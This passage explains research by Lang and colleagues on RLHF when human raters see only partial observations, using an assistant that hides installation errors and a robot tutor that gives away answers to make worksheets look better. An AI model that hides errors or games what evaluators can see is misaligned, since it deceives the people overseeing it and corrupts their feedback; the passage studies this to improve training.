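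A designer who knows what people infer from each observation can build that knowledge into the learning algorithm. In four tests with simulated people, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the right values. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the algorithm can't learn from comparisons how much the person minds errors being hidden.

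A similar problem could arise if a teacher judged a robot tutor only by the children's finished worksheets. Hints that gave away the answers would make the worksheets look better, and the teacher wouldn't know the robot had given them. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy judgements based on partial observations with a few more demanding ones based on full observations. In this case, the teacher would sometimes sit through a whole session.
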